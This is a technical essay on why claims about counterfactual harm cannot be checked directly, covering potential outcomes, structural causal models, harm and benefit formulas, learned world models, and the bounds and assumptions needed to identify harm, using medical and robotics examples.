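# Verifying Claims About Counterfactual Worlds That Can Never Be Observed

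## Harm as a comparison with a world that did not happen

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different, given what did happen. For example, someone might say, "She would have lived if the doctors had operated." Courts use counterfactuals to assign blame, and most ordinary talk of harm contains one, because saying that an action harmed someone usually means that the person would have been better off without it. Over the past hundred years, statisticians, computer scientists and philosophers have built a precise language for counterfactuals, but they have found no way to observe the other course of events, because it never takes place. Anyone who makes a claim about it therefore has to reason from a model of some kind, even if the model is only a hunch.

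Suppose a hospital uses an AI system that reads a patient's records and recommends a treatment, which a clinician may override. The system recommends a drug, the clinician prescribes it, and the patient dies. Even complete records cannot show whether the AI harmed this patient. That judgment requires a baseline, which is an alternative course of events to compare with, such as no recommendation or the recommendation a good specialist would have made. It also requires knowing what the clinician would have done under that baseline, because the recommendation made no difference if the clinician would have prescribed the same drug anyway. Finally, it requires knowing how this particular patient would have fared on whatever treatment the clinician would have chosen.

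### One outcome per patient

Leave the AI and the clinician aside for a moment and take only the drug. Each patient has two potential outcomes: the outcome that patient would have with the drug, written Y(1), and the outcome without it, written Y(0). Both belong to the patient whether or not anyone gives the drug. Let 1 stand for survival and 0 for death. The effect of the drug on that patient is then Y(1) − Y(0), and a value of −1 means that the drug killed someone who would otherwise have lived. Here are the patient from the hospital and another who did not get the drug:

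| Patient | What happened | Outcome with the drug, Y(1) | Outcome without the drug, Y(0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | took the drug | 0 (died) | ? |
| B | did not take it | ? | 1 (survived) |

Half the cells are empty, and adding more rows does not fill them. Copying B's survival into A's blank cell works only if A and B are alike in everything that affects survival.

The idea comes from farming. In *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments*, a translation of a 1923 Polish paper, Splawa-Neyman (1990) gave every plot in a field a list of "unknown potential yields", one for each crop variety that could be sown there. A plot grows one variety at a time, so the farmer learns only one yield from the list. Neyman pictured the yields as labelled balls in urns, with one urn for each variety. Drawing a plot's ball from one urn makes that plot's balls disappear from all the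 others. In 1974 the statistician Donald Rubin extended the scheme to studies in which the treatment is not randomised. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) recount this extension in *Causal Inference*, where they compare the field's main frameworks. They also explain that using the notation means assuming that "the drug" is one well-defined treatment and that one patient's outcome does not depend on what other patients receive. Vaccines violate the second assumption, since a person's risk of infection depends partly on whether the neighbours are vaccinated.

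Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, defined the fundamental problem of causal inference as the fact that nobody can observe both potential outcomes for the same unit, and therefore cannot observe the effect of a treatment on that unit. Holland emphasized the word "observe". A person who flicks a switch and sees the light come on feels sure that the room would otherwise have stayed dark, and is probably right. But that confidence depends on an assumption about how the room behaves, and it would weaken if the light had been flickering all evening for no apparent reason.

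Holland described two ways round the problem. His "scientific solution" is to assume that units are stable or interchangeable, as the person at the switch does, or as a laboratory scientist does who trusts that a piece of equipment will respond today as it did yesterday. His "statistical solution" is to estimate the average effect over a population instead of the effect on an individual. The average effect is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0), which equals the mean of Y(1) minus the mean of Y(0), so the two means can come from different people. In a randomised trial, chance alone determines which patients get the drug, so the difference in survival rates between the two groups estimates the average effect even though no individual effect is observed.

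That is enough for many purposes, but it does not answer the question about patient A. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) show why with an example in *Counterfactual harm*. Half of the people with a certain disease die if untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment 80% of patients recover, so the average effect is the same, a gain of 30 percentage points over no treatment. But only the second treatment kills people who would have lived without it. Detecting this difference requires knowing how the two potential outcomes, with and without treatment, are related in the same person. Neyman had faced the same problem in 1923. His formula for the error in comparing two crop varieties contained the correlation between their yields on the same plot, which he could not estimate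 directly. He advised assuming a perfect correlation and accepted that the resulting error estimate might be too large.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

If no one can observe the missing cell, a model can still supply a value for it. The standard tool is the structural causal model, which goes back to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it by four ingredients:

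- background factors, which are unobserved influences that come from outside the model;
- the variables that the model sets out to explain;
- one equation for each of those variables, which gives its value from its direct causes and its background factors;
- a probability for every combination of background factors.

The equations are deterministic. The values of the background factors determine everything else, so all the uncertainty is about those values. To represent an action, one replaces the equation for the variable acted on with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. For example, to represent forcing the drug on everyone, one replaces the equation that describes how doctors prescribe with "drug = yes".

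Such a model can answer three kinds of question, which Pearl arranged as a ladder. *From Probability to Counterfactuals* (Dörfler, van der Zander and colleagues, 2024) illustrates them with patients. The first kind is about what one sees, such as how likely a patient is to have both diabetes and high blood pressure. The second is about what follows if one acts, such as how likely a headache is to go away if the patient takes aspirin. The answer is an interventional quantity, the sort that a randomised experiment can estimate. The third kind is counterfactual, such as whether a patient who went without a vaccine and died would have lived with it. It concerns a case that is already closed, and it uses what happened in that case as evidence. According to *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026), interventional questions are typically about the future and counterfactual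 ones about the past.

The interventional and counterfactual effects of a choice can differ greatly. Wang and colleagues borrow an example from a textbook. Someone offers $10,000 for correctly guessing a coin flip, and the player guesses heads and loses. As a policy, guessing heads is no better or worse than guessing tails, so the interventional effect of the choice is zero. But given that the player guessed heads and lost, guessing tails would have won, so the counterfactual effect is $10,000.

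Bareinboim and colleagues work through all three kinds of question in one small medical model. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Of the resistant patients 95% show a symptom, high blood pressure, which nobody else shows. Doctors give a drug to 90% of the patients with the symptom and to 10% of those without it. With the drug, resistant patients live and all others die. Without it, a further background factor decides, and the chance of survival is 70% for resistant patients and 30% for the rest. From these equations one can calculate the following:

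| Kind of question | Question | Answer in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | How many of those who took the drug survived, and how many of those who did not? | 74% and 32% |
| Doing | How many would survive if everyone took the drug, and how many if no one did? | 25% and 40% |
| Imagining | Of those who went untreated and died, how many would have lived with the drug? | about 2% |

The drug lowers survival by 15 percentage points on average. The hospital's records, taken at face value, make it look very effective because doctors give it mostly to patients with the symptom, all of whom are resistant and would probably have lived anyway. The 2% covers only the patients who went untreated and died. Nearly all of them lacked resistance, and the drug would have killed them too.

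The same equations give an answer for a patient like A, who took the drug and died. In this model, such a patient must have lacked resistance, and patients without resistance survive untreated 30% of the time. So there is a 30% chance that A would have lived without the drug. No experiment could sample that outcome directly because, as Bareinboim and colleagues remark of their own example, one cannot resuscitate the dead and assign them to the other condition. The 30% figure comes from the equations, so its accuracy depends on theirs.

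### From the comparison to harm

On the counterfactual comparative account, the most widely held philosophical definition of harm, an action or event harms a person overall if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, had it not occurred. It benefits her if she would have been worse off. Carlson (2018), in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, stresses the word "overall", since a rescuer who breaks a man's leg while saving his life does him some harm but benefits him on balance. Carlson grants that the account is simple and explains how death can be a harm, though he argues against it. The best-known difficulty arises when a harmful act prevents a worse one. If one man punches another in the nose, and the victim would otherwise have taken a worse blow from a baseball bat, the punch counts as a benefit on this account, which many people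 find plainly false. Richens and colleagues keep the account but replace "had it not occurred" with a default action chosen to suit the case, such as a placebo when the question is about a medicine or standard clinical practice when it is about negligence, and then turn the account into a formula for expected harm.

Doctors get by with an informal sense of what harming a patient means. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2024) argues that autonomous systems have no such sense to guide them, so their designers need a formal definition. The need is sharpest in proposals for guaranteed safe AI (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which aim for a quantitative guarantee of safety instead of a report that testing found nothing wrong. In these proposals, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification states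 formally which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it fails to, so the guarantee is relative to that model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives as one example of a specification that the system should never take an action that may plausibly cause a human to be harmed, but concedes that neither harm nor causation is easy to formalise. If harm is a comparison with a baseline, the world model has to cover that baseline as well as the consequences of what the AI does. This includes how a clinician would have responded to a recommendation that the AI never made.

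### Meaning, data and checking

People who disagree about whether an AI system harmed someone sometimes disagree about what the claim means. Beckers and colleagues imagine a system that reads brain scans more accurately than human doctors do but misses one patient's operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family and the hospital agree that a human reader would probably have caught the tumour. The hospital replies that using the system was the best policy available, so the only fair comparison is with outcomes that could have occurred under that policy. More data would not settle the dispute, because the two sides have chosen different baselines. In *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), Adam Wingårdh raises a more radical worry about meaning, that in most ordinary cases of harm it may be neither true that the victim would have been better off otherwise nor true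 that he would not have been.

Even if the family and the hospital agree on a baseline, the data may not determine the answer. Statisticians call a quantity identified when the data and stated assumptions together allow only one value for it. A well-run randomised trial identifies average effects, but generally not individual harm, which depends on how each person's two potential outcomes are paired. Wang and colleagues point out that even randomised experiments do not reveal this pairing, and *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (2025) calls such pairings "fundamentally unobservable". Stronger assumptions can sometimes make individual harm identifiable. One example is that the treatment never makes anyone worse off, but in a dispute about harm, that assumes the very point being disputed.

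Even when a claim has a clear meaning and the data and assumptions fix a single value for it, that value can be wrong because an assumption is false. In Holland's light switch example, the assumption is hard to doubt, and anyone who does doubt it can flick the switch again. The hospital case is harder to check. The 30% for patient A follows exactly from a fully specified model. If the real question is about the AI's recommendation, the model also needs an equation for the clinician. Someone could test that equation against the clinician's decisions about other patients, but nothing that happens later to patient A or the clinician will reveal what the clinician would have done that day with different advice.

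## How a causal model computes harm

The 30% chance that patient A would have lived without the drug comes out of a calculation with three steps. Plecko and Bareinboim (2023), in *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations*, set them out as an algorithm, which they take from Pearl:

1. Infer the background factors. Start from their probabilities in the whole population and update these with everything observed in the case.
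2. Replace the action. Put the baseline action in place of the equation that produced the real one, and leave the other equations alone.
3. Recompute the outcome. Run the altered equations with the background factors from step 1.

The technical names for the steps are abduction, action and prediction.

For patient A, step 1 uses the death to rule out natural resistance, step 2 sets the drug to "no", and step 3 applies the 30% survival rate of untreated patients without resistance. Someone who skipped step 1 would treat A as a random patient, with a one-in-four chance of resistance, and would get 40%. That is the correct survival rate for a policy of giving the drug to nobody, but it ignores the evidence from A's death. Plecko and Bareinboim note that without its first step, the procedure yields only interventional quantities.

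*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, describes step 3 as running the altered model with the inferred background factors as its "random seed". In a computer simulation, the seed fixes all the chance events, so they are the same in any two runs that share a seed. The textbook also stresses that the three steps define a counterfactual in a structural causal model. Two people who use different equations for the same patient can therefore both follow the steps correctly and get different answers.

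### The formulas for harm and benefit

The three steps yield probabilities of outcomes. To get from there to harm, one also has to say how good each outcome is for the person, and then count only the cases in which the baseline would have been better. The formulas in *Counterfactual Harm* do both:

Harm: h(a, x, y; M) = Σ P(Y(ā) = y′ | a, x, y; M) × max{0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}

Benefit: b(a, x, y; M) = Σ P(Y(ā) = y′ | a, x, y; M) × max{0, U(a, x, y) − U(ā, x, y′)}

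The sums run over every outcome y′ that the baseline could have led to. The symbols mean the following:

- a is the action that someone took, and ā is the baseline action.
- x is the context, meaning facts about the case that the action cannot change, such as the patient's medical history.
- y is the outcome that happened.
- U is the utility, a number for how good an action and its outcome are for the person. In the simplest case it is 1 for survival and 0 for death.
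- M is the structural causal model.
- P(Y(ā) = y′ | a, x, y; M) is the result of the three steps: the probability that the outcome would have been y′ under the baseline, given what did happen.
- max{0, …} keeps a difference in utility if it is positive and otherwise puts 0 in its place.

Whoever uses the formulas has to choose the baseline action. Rival definitions of harm also exist, including one by Beckers and colleagues that compares the outcome with a default level of utility.

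As written, h judges a case after the fact. To judge an action in advance, one averages h over the outcomes the action might produce, weighting each by its probability. This gives the expected harm, E[h | a, x; M], and the same averaging gives the expected benefit. Richens and colleagues prove that the two are connected:

E[U | a, x] − E[U | ā, x] = E[b | a, x; M] − E[h | a, x; M]

The difference in expected utility between the action and the baseline equals expected benefit minus expected harm. For any pair of outcomes, one with the action and one with the baseline, either the harm or the benefit is zero, and the other is the size of the gap in utility. Benefit minus harm is therefore the difference in utility for that pair. Averaging over all pairs gives the difference in expected utility, which doesn't depend on how the outcomes are paired because the average of a difference is the difference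 of the averages.

A randomised trial can estimate the left side, which does not contain M, but both terms on the right depend on M. If one model puts expected benefit and expected harm each 0.1 higher than another model does, both give the same value for the left side, so comparing average outcomes cannot distinguish them. The equation also implies that an agent that only maximises expected utility will accept any extra harm that comes with an equal extra benefit. Richens and colleagues propose a penalty on harm to change this, but others have criticised the proposal.

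### Two treatments with the same survival rate

The formulas can tell apart the two treatments from the previous section: treatment 1, which cures 60% of patients and does nothing to the rest, and treatment 2, which cures 80% and kills 20%. Richens and colleagues build a model of these patients from three background factors, each independent of the other two:

- 50% of patients are robust, which means that they recover from the disease without help;
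- 40% are resistant to treatment 1;
- 20% are allergic to treatment 2.

One equation then determines whether each patient lives. An untreated patient lives if they are robust. A patient on treatment 1 lives if they are robust or are not resistant. A patient on treatment 2 lives if they are not allergic. Treatment 1 therefore leads to death only for patients who are resistant and not robust, who make up 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 of the total. Under treatment 2, the allergic patients die, and they also make up 0.2 of the total, so 80% of patients survive under either treatment.

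Because the background factors settle each patient's fate both with and without treatment, the model also sorts patients by what the treatment did for them:

| Out of 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Live with or without it | 50 | 40 |
| Live only because of it | 30 | 40 |
| Die only because of it | 0 | 10 |
| Die with or without it | 20 | 10 |

With no treatment as the baseline, and a utility of 1 for survival and 0 for death, expected harm is the share of patients in the third row. It is 0 for treatment 1, because only robust patients survive untreated and only patients who are not robust die on the treatment. For treatment 2, it is the share who are both robust and allergic, 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Expected benefit is the share in the second row, which is 0.3 for treatment 1 and 0.4 for treatment 2. Benefit minus harm is therefore 0.3 for both treatments (0.3 − 0 and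 0.4 − 0.1), which equals the rise in survival from 50% to 80%, as the theorem requires.

The same model also gives the harm for a single death. Suppose a patient took treatment 2 and died. Step 1 shows that the patient was allergic but leaves the probability of robustness at 50%. Steps 2 and 3 remove the treatment and show that the patient would have lived if robust, so the harm in this case is 0.5. One patient in five dies this way, so the expected harm is again 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. A patient who died on treatment 1 cannot have been robust, so the harm in that case is 0.

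### Why both runs need the same background factors

If the same patients take an inert pill, half of them die. Everyone who dies would also have died without the pill, so the true harm is 0.

Suppose someone estimates the harm with a simulator that runs a patient once with the pill and once without it, drawing new background factors for the second run. The patient dies in the first run with probability 0.5 and lives in the second with probability 0.5, so in 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of cases the pill appears to kill someone who would have lived. More runs only bring the estimate closer to 0.25.

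This error is easy to miss because the simulator also computes a benefit of 0.25 for the pill. The two cancel, giving the correct average effect of zero, and the simulator's predicted survival rates would exactly match those in a trial of the pill.

Fresh chance can also make the simulator understate harm. If a drug saves every patient who would have died and kills every patient who would have lived, and survival is again 50% with or without it, the simulator again computes a harm of 0.25, but the true figure is 0.5. For treatments 1 and 2, the simulator multiplies a 0.2 chance of death by a 0.5 chance of survival and gets 0.1 for both. This is wrong for treatment 1, and right for treatment 2 only because the model makes the allergy equally common among robust and other patients.

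Richens and colleagues also calculated harm for a real drug, the antipsychotic aripiprazole, using a model that other researchers had fitted to clinical trials. In that model, a patient's improvement is the sum of a randomly varying response to the dose and a second random term that doesn't depend on the dose. The calculation compares this improvement with what it would have been at a dose of zero. The second term is the same in both cases, so it cancels, and only worsening due to the drug counts as harm. Redrawing that term for the zero dose would have counted ordinary ups and downs in symptoms as harm from the drug. They found that a dose somewhat lower than the most effective one could cut expected harm by 90% while reducing the average improvement by only 2%.

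### What goes into the calculation

Apart from the facts of the case, the formulas need four inputs, and records or experiments supply none of them completely:

| Input | In the two-treatments example | Can anyone observe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Facts of the case (x, a, y) | took treatment 2 and died | Yes |
| Utility (U) | 1 for survival, 0 for death | Partly: people can report what they prefer |
| Baseline action (ā) | no treatment | No: someone has to choose it |
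| Equations (in M) | who lives under which treatment | Partly: a trial can check the survival rates that they imply |
| Distribution of background factors (in M) | 50%, 40% and 20%, all independent | Partly: a trial limits the possibilities but does not show how the factors combine in one person |

Some background factors can become observable. If the hospital had a test for the allergy, the result would become part of the context x. The figure of 0.1 also assumes that the allergy is independent of robustness. This is harder to check because, without such a test, the allergy can be observed only in patients who take treatment 2 and robustness only in those who go untreated.

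Richens and colleagues explicitly assume that the model is known and, for simplicity, that no unobserved influence affects both the choice of action and the outcome. When the model is unknown, they describe upper bounds on the harm instead of a single figure.

### Why most learned simulators skip the first step

Nobody can write down all the equations for something as complicated as a robot or a hospital ward, so the obvious substitute is a simulator that learns from data. In machine learning, such a simulator is called a world model, and it is usually a neural network trained on recordings to predict what follows an action. Each recording contains a situation, one action and its result. Training rewards the network for predicting that result, but no recording shows what a different action would have done under the same hidden conditions.

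Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026) explain in *WhatIf* that such a network learns the possible futures of each action separately. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, two agents that plan with learned world models, also sample the future of each candidate action independently. This does little damage to their planning, because picking the action with the best average result requires only averages, and independent samples get those right, although it may take more of them. But independent samples repeat the inert-pill error when they are used to estimate how often a change of action would make things worse in the same situation. Yang and colleagues warn that this "misstates harm in both directions".

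One paper proposes a model for robots that handle objects, which evaluates every candidate action under the same sampled mass, friction and chance disturbance. The paper describes experiments to test the model but reports no results. It usefully distinguishes judging a failed attempt from planning the next one. Judging whether a different push would have worked the first time requires holding all three factors fixed. A plan for the retry should keep the object's mass and friction but sample a new disturbance, because the original disturbance doesn't carry over to the second attempt.

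*World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, therefore requires step 1 to recover the unobserved randomness behind the recorded events as well as the state from which both runs start. Without a sound first step, a supposed counterfactual is "only conditional generation with causal language attached", according to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026). The paper gives the example of a robot grasping an object. Changing the direction of the grasp should change how the object moves afterwards, but not its mass or friction. If the mass or friction changes between two simulated runs, the comparison no longer isolates the effect of the decision, however realistic both runs look.

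*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) illustrates the problem with a boat in a hidden current. Before the boat sets off, a world model can at best predict its average position over all possible currents. When the boat arrives, its position shows how far the current pushed it. But when asked where another heading would have led, a standard world model returns the average over all currents again, without using this information. The paper proves that neither more recordings of the same kind nor a larger network can solve this without further assumptions.

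Its remedy is to take the observed outcome and add the difference between the model's predictions for the two actions. Suppose the model predicts that a boat heading north will end up 10 metres north, but a current carries it 3 metres east as well. For a westward heading the model predicts 10 metres west, and the corrected answer is 7 metres west, because the same current would have pushed the boat 3 metres east. In tests on four simulators, the predictions explained 38–46% of the variation in the true counterfactual outcomes without the correction and 86–96% with it. A planner using the correction found an action that would have reached the goal in 35–69% of events, compared with 14–23% for a planner that had the true simulator but didn't know the outcome.

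The correction works only if the current pushes the boat by about the same amount whatever its heading. It fails when the hidden factor changes the effect of the action itself, as when a worn motor delivers only a fraction of the power commanded. This is common in medicine. For example, the patient who died on treatment 2 has an observed outcome of 0, and average survival is 0.5 without treatment and 0.8 with it. The correction puts this patient's survival without treatment at 0 + 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, which is meaningless. The model with the three background factors gives 0.5.

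In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) add the missing step in a different way, using a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a prediction of the next state. Running the model backwards from what really happened recovers noise that would have produced that result. Running it forwards from the same noise with another action produces the counterfactual. The noise represents the background factors. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that several structural causal models can fit the same environment, and any of them will do for their purpose, which is to train an agent. The choice matters for a harm judgment, though, because the inert pill and the drug that reverses every patient's fate lead to identical survival rates.

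When the AI system is a language model, part of step 1 is easy. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) applies the three steps to language-model agents that act on a user's request, to find out what would have happened if the request had been different. The agent generated the random numbers behind its choice of words, so they are known, but the method has to infer the environment's background factors from the recorded episode. A hospital could likewise save the random numbers behind an AI recommendation and replay them exactly, but it would still have to infer the background factors of the clinician and the patient.

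## Why complete data can leave the answer open

Inferring a clinician's or a patient's background factors requires a model of how those factors produce what happens. The examples of the inert pill and the drug that reverses every patient's fate showed that two very different models can predict the same survival rates. For most claims about individuals, a larger trial would not rule out either model, and the proof is short.

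### Two models that agree on every trial

*Counterfactual World Models* compares two models in which a doctor can take one of two actions, a or a′, and the outcome is the patient's health score. In both models, each patient has one background factor, U, a number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The score under a is U in both models. The score under a′ is also U in the same-score model, but 1 − U in the mirror model.

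If U is spread evenly between 0 and 1, then so is 1 − U, because subtracting from 1 only reverses the interval. The two models therefore predict the same distribution of scores under a and the same distribution under a′. A trial that randomly assigns the actions and records only actions and scores can't show which model is true, even with infinitely many patients.

Suppose a patient received a and scored 0.9. Both models put this patient's U at 0.9. Under a′, the patient would have scored 0.9 in the same-score model and 0.1 in the mirror model. Both answers fit the data equally well, so the data cannot determine which is right. In *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, Shpitser and Pearl (2007) make this a general method of proof. They show that a quantity is not identified by finding two models that agree on all the available data but differ on that quantity.

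Expected harm also differs between the models, taking a′ as the baseline and the score as the utility. In the same-score model, nobody is worse off under a, so expected harm is 0. In the mirror model, everyone with U below one half would have done better under a′, and expected harm is 0.25. Expected benefit in the mirror model is also 0.25, so the average effect is zero in both models.

Someone who refuses to choose between the models could answer 0.5 for every patient. The average squared error of that guess is 1/12, and no method can guarantee a smaller one against both models. Someone who never saw the patient's score could guarantee the same error. So without an assumption about how the outcomes of the two actions are connected, observing the patient's outcome does not improve the guarantee, even though it ought to be the best evidence about that patient.

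*Counterfactual World Models* proves that training on factual records does not justify reusing the noise behind the real outcome under the other action, which Kim and colleagues do with their diffusion model. Relabelling the noise for one action only, so that 0.9 takes the place of 0.1, changes the counterfactuals but leaves every factual prediction the same. A better learning method does not help, because no score based on factual predictions can detect the relabelling.

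### How general the problem is

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that such examples are the normal case. Their causal hierarchy theorem concerns the three kinds of question on Pearl's ladder: seeing, doing and imagining. For almost every structural causal model, complete records leave the effects of some actions open, and the results of every possible experiment leave some counterfactuals open. *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023) explains that one can generally find two models that give the same answers about every intervention but different answers about counterfactuals.

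"Almost every" here means that the exceptions have measure zero, so a model picked at random has zero probability of being one. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) gives a simple exception, a fully deterministic model. If every treated patient lives and every untreated patient dies, there is no pairing of outcomes left to work out. Such exceptions can still be common in practice, because nobody picks the world's mechanisms at random. Engineers make light switches as close to deterministic as they can, which is why Holland's example is so easy to accept. Bareinboim and colleagues note that in parts of physics and molecular biology, scientists may know the mechanisms and can then compute any counterfactual directly. They consider this essentially hopeless in many practical settings, partly because people are involved.

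The theorem does not settle which counterfactuals experiments can determine. Shpitser and Pearl give a procedure that settles this for any counterfactual question about a given causal diagram, which shows what influences what but contains no equations. The procedure copies the diagram for each world in the question, with all copies sharing the same background factors, and merges variables that must take the same value in several worlds. It then tries to express the answer as a formula based on experimental results. The procedure is complete, meaning that if it fails, no such formula exists.

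Some counterfactuals pass. In the medical model from the first section, doctors give the drug to 29% of patients, and one can ask how many of those would have survived without it. A trial shows that 40% of all patients would survive if no one took the drug, and the records show that 32% of the untreated did survive. The 40% is an average over the two groups, so

0.40 = 0.71 × 0.32 + 0.29 × q,

which gives q ≈ 0.60. Of the patients who took the drug 74% survived, so it raised survival by 14 points in the group that received it, although giving it to everyone would lower survival by 15 points. This bit of algebra works whenever there are only two actions.

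The question about patient A does not pass. It concerns people who took the drug and died, and the death is an outcome of the action that is removed in the hypothetical. In nearly the same example, Shpitser and Pearl say that no experiment can reveal what share of the deaths among treated people would have been avoided without the treatment.

*Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments* (Correa, Lee and Bareinboim, 2021) extends the procedure to cases where only some experiments are possible, and to counterfactuals nested inside one another. One of its examples is how much exercise would protect the heart if cholesterol stayed at the level it would have had without the exercise. A claim that the hospital's AI caused a death is nested in a similar way, since it depends on how the patient would have fared on the treatment the clinician would have chosen after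 a different recommendation. The paper's algorithm is also complete, so if it fails, the diagram and the available experiments do not determine the answer.

### Bounds on harm from a perfect trial

Data that don't determine a value can still rule out some possibilities. Suppose a perfect trial shows that a share p₁ of patients survive with a treatment and a share p₀ survive without it. Let h be the share of patients the treatment kills, meaning those who die with it but would have lived without it. If survival has a utility of 1 and death has a utility of 0, h is the expected harm.

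Everyone in this group dies with the treatment, so h cannot exceed 1 − p₁. Everyone in it would live without the treatment, so h cannot exceed p₀ either. And if survival is lower with the treatment than without it, the treatment must kill at least enough people to account for the fall, which is p₀ − p₁. Therefore

max{0, p₀ − p₁} ≤ h ≤ min{p₀, 1 − p₁}.

Every value in this range is possible. For the two treatments that both raise survival from 50% to 80%, the range runs from 0 to 0.2. Here are three ways to pair the outcomes, all with exactly these survival rates:

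| Out of 100 patients | Least harm | In between | Most harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live with or without it | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| Live only because of it | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Die only because of it | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Die with or without it | 20 | 10 | 0 |

Treatment 1 is the left-hand column and treatment 2 the middle one. A regulator who saw only survival rates could conclude only that h lies between 0 and 0.2 for both treatments, and could not tell them apart however large the trial. The uncertainty is greater for a single death. One patient in five dies on each treatment, and the share of those deaths caused by the treatment is h divided by 0.2, which can be anything from 0 to 1.

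The bounds are more useful when a treatment lowers survival. The drug in the medical model cuts survival from 40% to 25%, so it must kill between 15 and 40 of every 100 patients. A trial can therefore prove harm without any assumption about pairing. It can prove the absence of harm only when everyone survives with the treatment or nobody survives without it. The width of the interval equals the smallest of four numbers: the survival rate and the death rate under each action. The bounds are therefore tight when either action has a nearly certain outcome.

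### Assumptions that close the interval

Getting a single number requires an assumption about how the outcomes pair up. The simplest is monotonicity, which here means that the treatment never kills anyone who would have lived without it, so h is 0. That is correct for treatment 1, but for treatment 2 it ignores the 10 deaths in 100 that the treatment causes. A trial can refute monotonicity if it shows that treatment lowers survival in the whole population or in a group that doctors can recognise. For instance, if doctors could test for the allergy, they would see that treatment lowers allergic patients' survival from 50% to 0. Without the test, the survival rates are consistent with monotonicity even when it is false, so any support for it has to come from elsewhere, such as knowledge of how the drug works in the body.

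For outcomes measured on a scale, a related assumption is rank preservation, under which a patient who does better than 90% of people on one treatment would also have done better than 90% on the other. This assumption fits the same-score model but not the mirror model. *Counterfactual World Models* points out that factual data can never confirm rank preservation.

Other assumptions look more technical but are just as strong. Researchers often use Gumbel-max models to reconstruct decisions that unfold in steps. These models score each possible outcome by adding a random number to the logarithm of its probability, and the outcome with the highest score happens. To compute a counterfactual, researchers keep the random numbers and change the probabilities. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) attributes the models' popularity to a property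 called counterfactual stability. Under stability, another action would have led to a different outcome only if it multiplies that outcome's probability by a larger factor than it multiplies the actual outcome's probability.

If a patient dies on treatment 2, stability implies that they would have died without it too, because removing the treatment multiplies the probability of death by 2.5 (from 0.2 to 0.5) and the probability of survival by only 0.625 (from 0.8 to 0.5). The same reasoning applies to any death on a treatment that raises average survival, so when the only outcomes are life and death, stability implies that such treatments never harm anyone. An analyst who chose a Gumbel-max model for convenience would therefore have assumed, without noticing, that treatment 2 harms no one. The model can also reproduce any set of outcome probabilities, so a trial that measures only those probabilities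 cannot refute it.

Lally and colleagues criticise Gumbel-max models on other grounds. In their example, a system moved to state 1 when it could have moved to state 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. From a different starting point, it would have moved to state 0 with probability 0.4 or state 2 with probability 0.6. Given the observed move, the Gumbel-max model changes these last two probabilities to 0.35 and 0.65. It makes state 2 more likely in the counterfactual, even though state 2 was possible in the real case and did not happen. Across all models that fit, each of these two counterfactual probabilities can be anything from 0 to 1.

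Lally and colleagues propose an extra condition called counterfactual monotonicity, which differs from the monotonicity above. Observing an outcome must not make it less likely in the counterfactual, and failing to observe a possible outcome must not make it more likely. In their example, this restores 0.4 and 0.6. Applied on its own to the two treatments, the condition would require that patients who died on treatment have at least a 50% chance of dying without it. At most half of the 20 deaths per 100 patients could then be caused by the treatment, which shrinks the interval to between 0 and 0.1. Treatment 2 lies at the upper end because the allergy is equally common among robust and other patients. If it were more common among robust patients, the true harm would exceed the limit. Lally and colleagues accept that a domain expert may find their assumptions unsuitable, and they provide formulas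 that don't rely on them.

### Disturbances that act separately from the action

The correction rule that worked for the boat also depends on an assumption about pairing, namely that changing the action would have had the same effect whatever the hidden disturbance was. *Counterfactual World Models* derives this assumption from physics, at least approximately.

Over a short time h, the motor and the current each move the boat by an amount proportional to h, and the two movements add together. The motor and the current interact only because the motor carries the boat to a slightly different place, where the current may be slightly different, and this effect is proportional to h². So over a short time, a change of heading makes nearly the same difference in every current. The rule's error, as a share of the uncertainty the current causes, also shrinks with h², so halving the time cuts it to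 about a quarter. The paper proves that in the worst case no other method with the same information improves faster.

The size of the error depends on the interaction, which is how much the effect of changing the action varies with the disturbance. The paper measures the error by dividing the squared error of the correction rule by that of the best prediction that ignores the observed outcome. The correction reduces error when this ratio is below 1 and increases it when the ratio is above 1.

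| Hidden factor | Interaction ratio |
|---|---|
| A fixed error added to a motor's command | at most 0.033 |
| A current with eddies five boat lengths across | 0.08 |
| A current with eddies little longer than the boat's move | 0.49 |
| A faulty motor that scales the command up or down | about 2 |
| The mirror model, with scores U and 1 − U | 4 |

The rise in explained variance from 38–46% to 86–96% came from four simulators with the favourable kind of hidden factor. The improvement came from the observed outcomes, because accuracy fell to between −15% and 6% when the researchers swapped outcomes between events with different disturbances. (A negative figure means that the predictions were worse than giving the average every time.) When a motor fault scaled the command, the model explained at most 11% of the variance with the correction and 41–42% without it. The correction also failed when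 a robot had to push a block, because a small disturbance there determines whether the robot touches the block at all. Even with perfect predictions of the averages, the corrected estimates of the block's velocity scored between −44% and 6%, while predictions that ignored the outcome scored 20–39%.

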